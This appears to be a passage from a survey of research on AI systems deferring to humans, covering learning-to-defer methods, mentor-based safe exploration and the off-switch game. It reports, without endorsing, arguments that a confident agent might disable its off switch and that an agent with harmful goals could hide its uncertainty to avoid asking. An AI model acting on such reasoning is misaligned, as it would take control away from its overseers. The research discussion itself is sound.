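Two methods from 2026 learn about people during use, without a stored history of random assignments. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* handles experts whose accuracy and availability both drift. After each decision, the system learns only whether the action it chose was right, not what the other experts would have said or, if it was wrong, what the correct answer was.

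The researchers tested three regimes. In the simplest, skills and availability stay fixed. In another, skills stay fixed, but each expert's chance of being available starts at 70% and moves slightly at random after every case. After 10,000 cases, it has typically moved by about 20 percentage points. In the hardest, the experts' skills drift as well. As with the yes-or-no filter of Bhatt and colleagues, the system sees who is available before it chooses.

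One test used 100,000 Reuters news stories in four categories. Each of three simulated experts was always right on two categories and guessed on the others. When the experts' skills were fixed, the system's accuracy rose faster than with random choice. When their skills and availability both drifted, its accuracy kept rising and it mostly consulted experts on stories they judged correctly. This is evidence that the method can follow gradual change, but random choice is a weak baseline.

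The other real dataset, CIFAR10H, adds people's labels to the CIFAR-10 photographs. The researchers simulated three experts by drawing answers from groups of these labels and adding errors, so each expert was right 43–45% of the time. The penalty for asking an expert was a twentieth of the penalty for an error. The baseline used its classifier's label if the classifier was at least 50% confident, and otherwise asked a randomly chosen available expert. The last two rows of the table are derived from the reported figures.

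| | Learned method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 65.2% | 61.5% |
| Average loss, including the cost of asking | 0.395 | 0.413 |
| Images sent to an expert | 95% | 55% |
| Expert accuracy on those images | 68% | 40% |
| Accuracy on images the system kept | 14% | 88% |

The learned method became good at choosing whom to ask, but not at deciding when to ask. It kept only 5% of the images and was little more accurate on them than random guessing among ten categories. The baseline's classifier was right on 88% of the images it kept. If the baseline had kept those images and its chosen experts had been right on 68% of the rest, overall accuracy would have been about 77%. This estimate is rough because experts may do worse on images that confuse a classifier. The test also held experts' skills and availability fixed, so it doesn't show how the method handles changes in either.

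Regret is the difference between the system's total loss and that of the best fixed rule chosen in hindsight. Over $T$ cases, the method's expected regret is guaranteed to grow no faster than $T^{2/3}$, so the average regret per case shrinks at least as fast as $T^{-1/3}$. Halving the bound on that average takes eight times as many cases. If one action is almost certainly best in every case, the bound on total regret improves to $\sqrt{T}$, but the researchers do not claim that their test data meet this condition.

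The guarantee rests on strong assumptions. One fixed linear rule must do as well, on the surrogate loss used for training, as the best such rule for each individual case, which is hard to meet when people's skills are shifting. The sequence of cases, skills and availability must also be set in advance, so the guarantee allows for experts who tire over the day but not for experts who tire because the system sent them too much work. The Reuters test also used a different update rule from the one in the proof.

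### Learning while keeping to a quota

Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, combine learning with workload limits, where each person or AI model has a target share of the cases over the long run. They prove that if everyone's expertise is known, the best policy sends a case with features $x$ to the person or model $j$ with the highest $\mu_j(x)-\lambda_j$. Here $\mu_j(x)$ is the chance that $j$ will be right, and $\lambda_j$ is the shadow price of $j$'s time.

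Their system has to learn both quantities. It estimates the price from a running count of how far each person is ahead of their target share. If $\alpha_j$ is that share and $I_{t,j}$ is 1 when person $j$ gets case $t$, the count changes by

$$Q_{t+1,j}=\max\big(0,\;Q_{t,j}+I_{t,j}-\alpha_j\big),$$

and the system subtracts $\eta Q_{t,j}$ from the person's estimated chance of being right. In most of their experiments $\eta$ is 0.5. Suppose Ana and Ben should each take half the cases and both counts start at zero. After Ana gets the first case, her count is 0.5 and her score falls by 25 percentage points. She will get the next case only if she is more than 25 points better at it than Ben. If Ben gets it, her count returns to zero.

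A larger $\eta$ keeps workloads closer to their targets but lowers accuracy. Wu and colleagues prove that the system's total shortfall from the best policy is at most $\eta T$ plus the loss from having to learn. At $\eta = 0.5$, the setting they tested, this bound allows an extra error on half of all cases. That is too loose to be useful, so the evidence for this setting comes from their experiments.

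In one experiment, two classifiers trained on images from different hospitals divided up 2,000 images from a third. With equal shares, the error rate was about 23%. An optimistic estimate of the error rate was 16%, with expertise learned from all the test data and no workload limits. In another experiment, a human annotator and a neural network divided up noisy photographs. The system beat random assignment at every division of work tested, as it did with the other kinds of data. In these experiments, the researchers counted all errors equally and revealed the right answer immediately.

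A bank would get much poorer feedback. Fraud can take weeks to appear, and if an analyst turns an application down, the bank may never find out whether it was fraudulent. An analyst who refuses too many customers would therefore have far fewer recorded errors than one who approves too many.

Wu and colleagues also tried assigning cases in batches. On bank marketing data, batches of 100 gave slightly fewer errors than one case at a time, because the system could compare the cases before dividing them. Very small batches made workloads harder to balance, and very large ones delayed learning. Batching also makes each case wait for the rest of its batch, and the error rates don't account for that delay.

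### When choosing among people pays

Bhatt and colleagues conclude that orchestration, their word for choosing among helpers, is worthwhile only when helpers differ in performance or cost. They measure the potential gain in accuracy by dividing the highest accuracy that any choice of helpers could achieve by the accuracy of choosing at random. If everyone is equally good at every kind of question, the ratio is 1 and choosing cannot improve accuracy, though it can still save money if some helpers are cheaper. Their formal theorem is narrower than their conclusion. It shows that problems exist in which differences between helpers produce a gain of a given size, but it does not give the gain for any particular team.

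The ratio can also be high when a bank doesn't need a clever system. If Ana is right on 90% of all alerts and Ben on 70%, the ratio is 0.9/0.8, or about 1.13, but the bank can get the full benefit by always asking Ana. If Ana has time for only half the alerts, the bank can't do this. And if her advantage is the same on every alert, average accuracy will be 80% whichever half she gets.

When workloads are fixed, choosing who gets which case improves accuracy only if one analyst's advantage over the other varies from case to case. Suppose address mismatches and forged documents are equally common. Ben is right on 85% of mismatches and 55% of forgeries, and Ana is right on 90% of both. If Ben takes the mismatches and Ana takes the forgeries, they get 87.5% right, compared with 80% under random assignment. Wu and colleagues prove the general version of this result for two decision-makers. Even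 if one is better at everything, that person should take the cases where their advantage is largest.

### The analyst whom the system stops asking

Like the invoice agent that settled on Ben early, any system that learns from its own assignments gets one-sided feedback about people. If it rates an analyst too highly, it keeps sending her alerts and her mistakes bring the rating down, but a rating that is too low can last because she gets fewer alerts that could correct it.

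Suppose a bank gives each new analyst ten trial alerts and stops using anyone who gets fewer than eight right. An analyst who is right 85% of the time has an 18% chance of failing. From a team of nine such analysts, the bank would lose between one and two on average, and those analysts would have no chance to improve their ratings. CoBot had the same problem when it assumed that nobody would answer and so had no reason to ask.

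One remedy is a quota, as in Wu and colleagues' system, where everyone with a positive target share keeps getting cases. A simple version that always used its current best estimates did about as well as Thompson sampling, which explores by drawing estimates at random from those the evidence makes plausible. Wu and colleagues think the quotas forced enough exploration by themselves. But a quota guarantees only how many cases an analyst gets, not which kinds. If the system wrongly rates Ben as poor at spotting forged documents, it can fill his quota with address mismatches and leave the mistake uncorrected.

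*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* instead describes a system that occasionally chooses an action at random. In the Reuters test, the chance of this fell from 50% at the start to about 3% by the end, which adds up to about 6,100 of the 100,000 decisions. The system gives more weight to results from actions it was unlikely to choose. If it had a 2% chance of consulting an expert, the result counts 50 times as much. This removes the bias on average, but one lucky answer can move the estimates a long way. Some of the random actions are also guesses at the answer itself, and a bank could hardly let a random guess approve an account.

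Alves and colleagues propose occasionally giving analysts randomly chosen alerts. This would change only who decides each alert, and their results suggest that it would add little to the total cost. In the main setting with fewer alerts, random assignment cost 4.0 per 100 alerts and their method cost 3.4, so assigning 5% of alerts at random would raise the total by about 0.03, or 1%. The drawback is that measuring an analyst's accuracy this way would be slow. An analyst who handles 1,000 alerts would get about 50 of them at random, enough to estimate an accuracy of 85% only to within ten percentage points.

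### Fatigue and fair shares

Employers could also judge analysts fairly by comparing them on randomly chosen alerts. Alves and colleagues warn that their method could send the hardest cases to the most skilled analyst, which would lower her recorded accuracy, as hard images did for the senior radiologist. This could affect people's jobs, since employers routinely evaluate analysts on their performance. Analysts given equal numbers of alerts could still have unequal workloads, but the researchers leave fairness to future work, and their experiments do not show how unevenly the method divided the hard cases.

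A limit on the number of cases also doesn't distinguish an analyst's last alert of the day from her first. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets human accuracy change with the amount of work already done. Its system, FALCON, uses a Markov decision process like Friday's, in which each situation consists of the current case and the person's cumulative workload. The system earns a reward for each correct final decision, and its designers set a lower and an upper limit on how much work the person gets. During training, an adjustable penalty for breaking these limits works much like a shadow price.

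Fatigue could add more to the cost of asking Ana than her time does. Suppose, as an invented example, that every alert lowers her accuracy by 0.1 percentage points for the rest of the day and she still has 100 alerts to come. One extra alert now will cause 0.1 additional errors on average. If an error costs 100, that adds 10 to the cost of asking her, twice the 5 that the agent counted for her time. The same alert would add almost nothing at the end of the day, when few alerts remain, although Ana would then be at her least accurate. To weigh these effects, a bank would have to measure how its own analysts' accuracy changes over a shift, using alerts of similar difficulty throughout the day.

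## Asking a mentor before an irreversible mistake

A bank can assign some fraud alerts at random to learn about its analysts, because it can absorb the loss from a few bad assignments. CoBot could take a wrong turn and try again. An agent that controls a spacecraft or helps with surgery can't learn this way, because one bad action may do harm that no later success makes up for.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) illustrates the problem with two possible worlds. In the first, action A brings a reward of 1 every time, while action B leads to a trap, where the reward is 0 forever whatever the agent does. In the second, the effects of A and B are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can only find out by trying an action, and if it picks the wrong one, it can't recover. No learning method does well in both worlds. Methods that explore at random eventually enter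 every trap they come across.

Small risks also add up. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe at each of 1,000 steps, its chance of finishing without one is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. To raise that to 99%, it would have to cut the risk at each step to about 0.001%.

Learning theory usually sets the easier target of shrinking the average loss per step over time. An agent that makes 100 errors in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in its first million has cut its error rate from 1% to 0.1%, but it has made ten times as many errors. If any of them could be fatal, the total is what matters. Some theories also measure an agent's performance only from its current state onwards. By that measure, an agent in Kosoy's trap performs perfectly, since no other action there would do better.

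### The mentor model

One way to avoid an irreversible mistake is to let the agent ask a mentor, a person whose choices the designers assume to be safe. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the agent sees its situation at each step and either acts or asks. If it asks, it defers to the mentor's choice.

Let $\mu_t$ be the probability that the agent's action at step $t$ avoids a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet, and let $\mu_t^m$ be the same probability for the action the mentor would take in that situation. Multiplying these probabilities over all $T$ steps gives the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. The agent's shortfall, compared with the mentor, is

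$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t^m-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t .$$

The aim is to bring both this shortfall and the share of steps with a question towards zero as $T$ grows. Achieving only one of these is easy, since an agent can avoid any shortfall by always asking, or avoid questions by never asking. The invoice agent could add the cost of a question to the cost of an error, but here the two quantities stay separate because it is hard to say how many questions are worth asking to avoid a catastrophe.

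The agent never observes $\mu_t$, because in real life people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. The agent therefore has to learn from the mentor's answers alone.

### Kosoy's advisor

Kosoy calls the mentor an advisor, who must meet two conditions in every situation. The advisor must never take an action that leads to a trap, and must take the best long-run action with a probability greater than some small number $\epsilon$. The advisor can otherwise be mediocre, and in a world without traps, even someone who chooses at random can qualify. The agent is supposed to end up doing nearly as well as the best possible policy, so it can't simply defer every time.

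The agent starts with a list of $N$ hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis describes how the world works and how the advisor behaves. At regular intervals, the agent draws a hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, and follows the best plan for it. Before each action, the agent checks every remaining hypothesis. If the advisor would never take this action under one of them, the action might lead to a trap, so the agent defers to the advisor. It then updates the probabilities using the advisor's choice and what happens next, and drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a cut-off $\eta$.

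Suppose the finance director is the invoice agent's advisor, and the agent has two equally likely hypotheses about a certain kind of invoice. Either the director pays 20% of them or never pays them. A single payment rules out the second hypothesis, and the agent can then treat paying as safe. Each refusal makes the first hypothesis less likely. With a cut-off of 5%, the agent drops it after 14 refusals in a row and stops considering payment. A director who does pay 20% of these invoices has a 4.4% chance of refusing 14 in a row, so the agent can occasionally reach the wrong conclusion.

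The proof depends on how much the agent learns from each deferral. The agent defers only when its remaining hypotheses disagree about what the advisor might do, so watching the advisor always provides at least a minimum amount of information. The agent's initial uncertainty, measured as entropy, is $\ln N$, so the average number of deferrals is at most proportional to $\ln N/(\eta\epsilon)$. The agent can enter a trap only if it has dropped the true hypothesis, which has probability at most $\eta(N-1)$.

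Kosoy's theorem covers an agent that gives future rewards slightly less weight than present ones, so it effectively looks ahead a limited number of steps, $h$. With suitable settings, its average loss compared with the best policy shrinks at least as fast as $h^{-1/4}$, while the number of deferrals grows roughly as $h^{1/4}$. If the agent looks 16 times further ahead, the bound on its loss halves and the bound on its deferrals doubles, so the bound on the share of steps on which it defers falls to an eighth.

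But the guarantee takes a very long time to become useful. The bound on loss also contains a factor of $N^{3/2}$, which is 1,000 for a list of 100 hypotheses. The agent would have to look a trillion steps ahead just to cancel this factor, and a realistic agent would need far more than 100 hypotheses.

### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter's agent, in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), also keeps a probability for each model of the world. It judges every plan by the least favourable model it still considers plausible, and picks the plan that scores best. If even that plan looks bad, the agent defers to a mentor. A single setting controls how many models count as plausible, and therefore how pessimistic the agent is.

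Suppose an agent has two models of what a new kind of payment would do. Under the first, which has a probability of 98%, the payment gains 10. Under the second, which has a probability of 2%, it loses 100. The expected gain is 7.8, so an agent that maximised expected value would pay. A pessimistic agent instead assumes that the worst of its plausible models is true. If those models must cover 99% of the probability, they include the second one, so the agent expects to lose 100 and defers to its mentor. If they only had to cover 95%, the agent would ignore the second model and pay.

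Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause an event of a kind that has never happened before, even if its designers didn't think to list that kind of event. Past experience can't rule out a model in which everything works as usual until the first such event and then goes permanently wrong. An agent that considers such models plausible will avoid plans that cause the event. They also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while its probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero.

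Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, point out that this last guarantee measures performance from wherever the agent has ended up, so it doesn't penalise earlier mistakes. The method also needs a set of models that includes the true world or something close to it, and updating the probabilities of all of them is usually impractical in a complex environment.

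### When a few questions are not enough

Plaut, Zhu and Russell use similarity between situations instead of a list of possible worlds. They assume that an action the mentor took in situation $x'$ is nearly as safe in a similar situation $x$. Under this assumption, which they call local generalisation, taking that action in $x$ instead of the one the mentor would take there raises the probability of catastrophe by at most $L\lVert x-x'\rVert$, where $\lVert x-x'\rVert$ is the distance between the two situations and $L$ limits how quickly the risk can grow with distance.

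They then prove that this assumption isn't enough. If the share of steps on which an agent asks for help falls to zero, there are worlds in which the agent becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as the number of steps grows, even though the mentor never would.

Suppose every situation is a number between 0 and 1, and that range is split into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and a coin toss decides which. The risk is zero at the edges of a section and highest in the middle, so neighbouring sections can have different safe actions without violating local generalisation. Because each section has its own coin toss, the agent can't use a mentor's answer about one section to work out the safe action in another.

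If $L$ is 1, each wrong action carries an average catastrophe risk of 0.0025%. But an agent that takes a million steps and asks 1,000 questions learns the right action in at most 1,000 of the 10,000 sections and has to guess in the other 9,000. It will take the wrong action about 450,000 times, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 0.001%. In the general proof, the number of sections grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of steps.

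### Distance from past cases

The mentor in that world follows a rule with 10,000 unrelated parts, which no agent could learn from a few answers. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the agent to know a set of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn.

One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the set contains a policy for every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. Rules of the form "take a biopsy of any spot larger than a certain size" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule would require a biopsy of a small spot but not of a larger one. If the VC dimension is finite, the theorem holds as long as the situations are reasonably spread out, so that the agent doesn't keep facing the hardest ones. It holds for any sequence of situations if the set of policies has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a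 stricter requirement.

The agent gives each candidate policy a weight. Now and then, at random, it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answer. At each step, it uses the weights to choose a policy, which proposes an action. The agent then looks through its recorded cases for the most similar one in which the mentor took that action. If that case is similar enough, the agent takes the action without asking. Otherwise, it asks the mentor and records the answer.

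For example, suppose an agent must decide what to do about spots on X-rays. It has two recorded cases, a 3 mm spot that the mentor left alone and an 8 mm spot for which the mentor ordered a biopsy. When a policy proposes an action, the agent asks the mentor unless the mentor chose that action for a spot within 0.5 mm of the new one. If the policy proposes leaving a 3.1 mm spot alone, the agent goes ahead, because the mentor left alone a spot only 0.1 mm smaller. If the policy proposes leaving a 5 mm spot alone, the agent asks, because the nearest spot that the mentor left alone is 2 mm smaller. The agent also asks before leaving a 7.8 mm spot alone, because the mentor ordered a biopsy for the 8 mm spot.

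The proof multiplies the number of mistakes by the harm each can do. Learning from the mentor's answers limits how often the agent's choice differs from the mentor's, and the distance test limits the added risk each time it does. The designers shrink the permitted distance for longer runs, so that the harm per mistake falls faster than the number of mistakes rises. If situations differ in only one feature, such as size, a million steps might produce 100 mistakes, each adding at most 0.01% to the risk, for a total of at most 1%.

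The table shows how the bounds change with the number of steps and features. It leaves out constants and logarithms, so it gives only the general pattern.

| Steps | Features | Added risk of catastrophe | Steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 billion | 1 | 0.1% | 3% |
| 1 million | 10 | 52% | 72% |
| 1 billion | 10 | 37% | 61% |

Both quantities approach zero, but with ten features they fall extremely slowly. On the same rough calculation, the share of steps with a question would reach 10% only after $10^{42}$ steps. This is because the agent needs a recorded case near every situation it might meet. If each feature runs from 0 to 1 and the agent needs a case for every interval of 0.1, one feature requires 10 cases, two require 100 and ten require 10 billion. Real X-rays and most office tasks have far more than ten features.

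### Earning rewards as well as avoiding catastrophe

An agent that avoids catastrophe may still do its job badly. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extend the earlier result to worlds in which every action affects what happens next and nobody resets the agent. They start the agent and the mentor from the same place, let each follow its own course, and compare their total rewards. If the agent falls into a trap that the mentor avoided, it keeps falling further behind for the rest of the run.

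The proof splits the agent's loss into two parts. One comes from reaching worse situations than the mentor would have, and the other from choosing worse actions in those situations. Local generalisation now applies to where actions lead, so an action the mentor took in a similar situation will probably lead to much the same outcome. If the agent's mistakes together add 1% to the probability of leaving the mentor's course, the agent loses at most about 1% of the total reward on average. An algorithm that keeps the total risk of catastrophe low in every world therefore also earns nearly as much as the mentor.

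Plaut and colleagues think this may be the first proof that an agent can earn high rewards and gradually stop needing help in an unknown, dangerous world with an unlimited number of situations. Kosoy's theorem covers only a finite number of situations, but Kosoy's agent can eventually do much better than a mediocre advisor, while the agent in Plaut and colleagues' proof is only sure to do about as well as its mentor. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it takes too much computation.

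### What the theorems assume about the mentor

An agent that only matches its mentor's performance can be just as careless. If the mentor has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe at each of 1,000 steps, an agent that does equally well may avoid catastrophe only 37% of the time. In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if none exists, it may be better to avoid the application. Kosoy's first condition is stricter because it rules out even one fatal error, which few surgeons or pilots could promise. The theorems also assume that it is already settled what counts as a catastrophe, though people can disagree about this.

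The mentor also answers every question immediately. Suppose an agent meets 1,000 unfamiliar situations and the mentor fails to answer in 5% of them. If the agent guesses in those 50 cases, with a 2% risk of catastrophe each time, it has about a 36% chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. It should wait instead if waiting is safe, but Friday's users learned that waiting can also cause harm.

Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a method for agents that have no mentor but do have a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. The fallback earns no reward. Acting earns reward in situations like those in training, but it could do unlimited harm in very unfamiliar ones. At first, the agent acts only in situations within a limited distance of its training, and it stops acting in any part of that area where the results are bad. The designers can let it explore further if it has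 more time to learn.

The agent's average loss approaches zero if situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution and rewards change gradually with distance. The second condition fails if the agent can reach a cliff edge without warning. Plaut suggests that agents might learn from close calls, such as two cars that almost collide, but says that a gradual measure of risk cannot easily represent two very similar situations when only one is a disaster.

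The distance rule has the same difficulty. If the risk of cancer jumped for spots larger than 3 mm, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm would need different decisions, and the agent would be wrong to treat them as similar. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues reply that a good description of the X-rays would place these two spots far apart. The agent needs accurate distances to its past cases, though not the full description. They acknowledge that this is much like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

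### Asking for help in a video game

Experiments with trained agents show how difficult this detection can be. In CoinRun, a simple video game, an agent has to jump over walls and gaps and avoid enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, and after training the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the right-hand wall. It could still jump and avoid enemies, but it had learned to reach the wall instead of the coin, and nothing in its training showed which was the real goal.

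Plaut and colleagues let this agent call for help, after which a trained expert program took over for the rest of the level. They varied how readily the agent asked, and compared its average score with that of an agent that asked in a randomly chosen share of levels. Two simple rules worked best. The agent either asked when the probability it gave to its preferred move fell below a threshold, or asked with the same small probability at every step. More elaborate detectors, including one that used several networks and another that learned the boundary of normal data, did no better than asking in randomly chosen levels.

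The second rule gives the agent a 0.5% chance of asking at each step, whatever the situation, so the longer a level takes, the more likely the agent is to ask at least once. An agent that finishes in 100 steps has a 39% chance of asking, while one still stuck after 500 steps has a 92% chance. Time spent without success was a better sign of trouble than anything the elaborate detectors found in the game.

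This result gives little reassurance about irreversible mistakes. The rule works because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun, so the agent can wait there until it happens to ask. If touching the wall were fatal, many calls for help would come too late. Average scores also ranged only from roughly 8.2 to 9.6, which left little room for improvement, and Plaut describes all the methods as moderately successful at best. The expert was a program that always took over when asked, so the experiment didn't test how a real person would respond.

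Plaut suspects that the detectors failed because a small yellow coin in a new place is a much subtler change than the ones researchers usually test them on. Most of the picture looks the same, but the right action is different. A distance measure based on the picture would have to weight the coin's position heavily, and the agent had no way to learn that it mattered.

### A research agenda for unfamiliar situations

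Plaut studies how an agent can detect that it is in an unfamiliar situation, and what it should do then. More training can't eliminate unfamiliar situations. If a coffee-making robot has only ever worked on a clear counter, it hasn't learned whether it may knock over a vase to reach the mugs. Designers could add vases to the training, but they can't include everything that might stand on a counter. Constant supervision could catch such errors, but it takes too many people, and people often react too slowly.

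Researchers often can't measure unfamiliarity directly in language models because companies don't publish the training data, so Plaut uses uncertainty as a substitute. In tests of 15 models on five sets of multiple-choice questions, models trained for chat were poorly calibrated, and more capable ones were no better. However, the probability a model gave its chosen answer still helped to predict whether that answer was right, more so in more capable models.

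A designer can sometimes use a model's reported probability of being right without correcting it. In an idealised case, a model might report 90% whenever it is right and 80% whenever it is wrong. These figures are badly calibrated, but an agent that asks its mentor whenever the figure is below 85% would ask about every error and nothing else. The designer needs a record of right and wrong answers to find that threshold, which may not work on unfamiliar questions.

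Another experiment gave 12 language models 144 simulated tasks involving software tools. There was no mentor, but the models could quit. When the instructions merely mentioned this option, the average safety score rose by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. When the instructions told the models to quit if they couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information, it rose by 0.40, while the average helpfulness score fell by only 0.03. Another language model gave the scores. Plaut notes that the comparison doesn't show whether the option to quit caused the improvement, because the longer instructions also reminded the models to be careful.

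### Situations that nobody understands

All these methods assume the agent will ask when it should. An agent with harmful goals could hide its uncertainty and avoid asking. Plaut accepts this and says the approach is meant for training agents, not for catching harmful ones later. It aims to make the agent unsure of its objective during training, so asking helps it find out what people want.

A more basic objection is that a powerful agent may meet situations that no person understands. For example, it might propose a new drug or a change to a power grid that no expert could assess. The agent could recognise that the situation is unfamiliar and ask, but the mentor would have to guess. In the model of Plaut, Zhu and Russell, the agent would record that guess like any other answer and rely on it later in similar situations.

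Kosoy's conditions deal with part of this problem. A mentor who doesn't understand a plan can refuse it, which avoids traps as long as doing nothing is safe. But the second condition requires the mentor to choose the best action some of the time. If the best action is a plan that nobody understands, and the mentor always refuses it, this condition fails and the agent never learns to carry out the plan. In an emergency where doing nothing is fatal, a mentor who doesn't understand the plan could fail both conditions.

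The closest the proponents come to a reply is to limit where people should use such agents. Plaut, responding to the related worry that a few people can't supervise a great many agents, argues that nobody should deploy agents in high-stakes work unless people can at least partly supervise them. This is sensible, but companies or governments would have to follow the advice, and Plaut expects commercial pressure to discourage them. This is partly why researchers are working on agents that fall back on a safe action when they have no mentor. Such an agent could reject a plan that nobody understands, giving up the plan's benefits, but somebody would still have to know that the fallback was safe in that situation.

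## Choosing whose judgement of values to learn from

The theorems about mentors assume that the mentor chooses well. An agent may also be unsure what a person wants, which can give it a reason to let that person decide. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to maximise a person's utility, a number for how good an outcome is for her, without knowing exactly what she values. The robot can carry out its plan at once, without letting her stop it, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the plan and defer to her, and she then lets it go ahead or switches the robot off.

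Suppose the plan is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the robot defers and she always judges correctly, the plan goes ahead only when it is good, so deferring is worth 6 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a person who never errs is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

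If she instead errs with probability $e$, whether the plan is good or bad, deferring is worth

$$0.6(1-e)\times 10 - 0.4e\times 10 = 6-10e.$$

This is more than 2 only if $e$ is below 0.4. The robot acting alone would be wrong 40% of the time, so it gains by deferring to anyone who is wrong less often, as the invoice agent did with Ana and Ben. The game does not count the time of the person being asked. If asking her lowered the payoff by 1, she would have to be wrong less than 30% of the time for deferring to be worthwhile.

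The robot's incentive to defer therefore depends on both its own uncertainty and its estimate of the human's expertise. A robot that is 95% sure the plan is good should defer only to someone who errs less than 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler has poor judgement. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

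Designers could try to keep a robot correctable by making it less confident than the evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this strengthened the robot's incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had many possible actions. Overconfidence is also harmful because the robot then acts when it should defer, as the invoice agent did.

### When each side knows something different

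In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one of its examples, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows which version the deletion code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

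| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always defers, the human has to decide from her version alone. She should refuse on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and accept on version 2.0, where it is worth 2, so the average result is 1. Even though she makes no errors of reasoning, the agent can raise that average to 1.75 by running the older code without asking, since the worst outcome is −1, and deferring only on the newer code.

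An agent that could consult her would do better still, because it could ask which version she has and run the code only if it matched, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that the agent can always defer without loss if the person knows everything relevant that it knows. When each knows something relevant that the other doesn't, the effects of information are less predictable, and giving the person more of it can make it optimal for the agent to defer less.

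### When the agent has finished learning

A well-known objection is that an agent loses its incentive to defer once it is confident about what people want. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* adds that an agent that foresees this may resist being switched off even while it is unsure. Suppose the person in the first example errs 10% of the time, so deferring is worth 5. If the robot could disable the switch, watch her for a month and become 98% accurate at judging plans, deciding alone would be worth 5.8. Unless the delay reduced that value by more than 0.8, the robot would do better to disable the switch now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In their game, the robot can learn about the person's values only from whether she switches it off.

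Designers can't avoid the problem by making people's behaviour uninformative to the agent, because the agent defers to people only because it expects their choices to reflect what is valuable. If their choices do reflect that, the agent can learn from watching them.

Defenders of the approach reply that an agent that really is right 98% of the time does little harm by not deferring, because most attempts to overrule it would be mistakes. This is correct if the agent's confidence is justified, but an agent can become very confident in a wrong answer if it never considered the right one. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour, and is unsure only about the colour. More evidence would help it identify the colour but wouldn't change its plan to make paperclips. Arbital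 argues that any set of possibilities people currently know how to write down would probably lead to a goal far from what they value.

Another reply is that real agents are far from having learned everything, so their uncertainty can still be useful while researchers improve the agents' models of people. This is reasonable for an assistant that pays invoices, where designers can also enforce approval through access controls. It is a weaker answer for an agent that can plan around the switch, because such an agent could act on what it expects to learn later.

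### What a teacher's mistakes reveal

Agents usually learn values from many people. In reward learning, which companies use to train language models, people compare pairs of outcomes and the system infers a reward function that scores each outcome. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) notes that three well-known projects treated all their feedback as coming from one teacher, although their annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

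The standard model of a teacher is noisy choice, also called Boltzmann rationality. If outcomes $i$ and $j$ have utilities $U(i)$ and $U(j)$, the probability that the teacher picks $i$ is

$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,[U(i)-U(j)]}}.$$

The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the teacher picks the better option. At $\beta=0$ the teacher guesses at random, and as $\beta$ grows the error rate approaches zero. Mistakes are also rarer when the options differ more in value. Expertise in this model therefore depends on the question as well as the person.

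| Teacher | Picks the better option, gap of 1 | Picks the better option, gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta=0$ | 50% | 50% |
| $\beta=1$ | 73% | 88% |
| $\beta=5$ | 99.3% | 99.995% |

The teacher with $\beta=5$ is the best one to ask which option is better. But if the agent needs to know how much better it is, the teacher with $\beta=1$ can tell it more. Suppose the gap between the options is equally likely to be 1 or 2, and the agent asks for 100 independent judgements of the same pair. It should expect about 27 mistakes from the less reliable teacher if the gap is 1 and 12 if it is 2, so it can identify the gap correctly about 97% of the time. The more reliable teacher will probably make no mistakes if the gap is 2, but also has a 51% chance of making none if it is 1, so the agent would identify the gap correctly only about 74% of the time.

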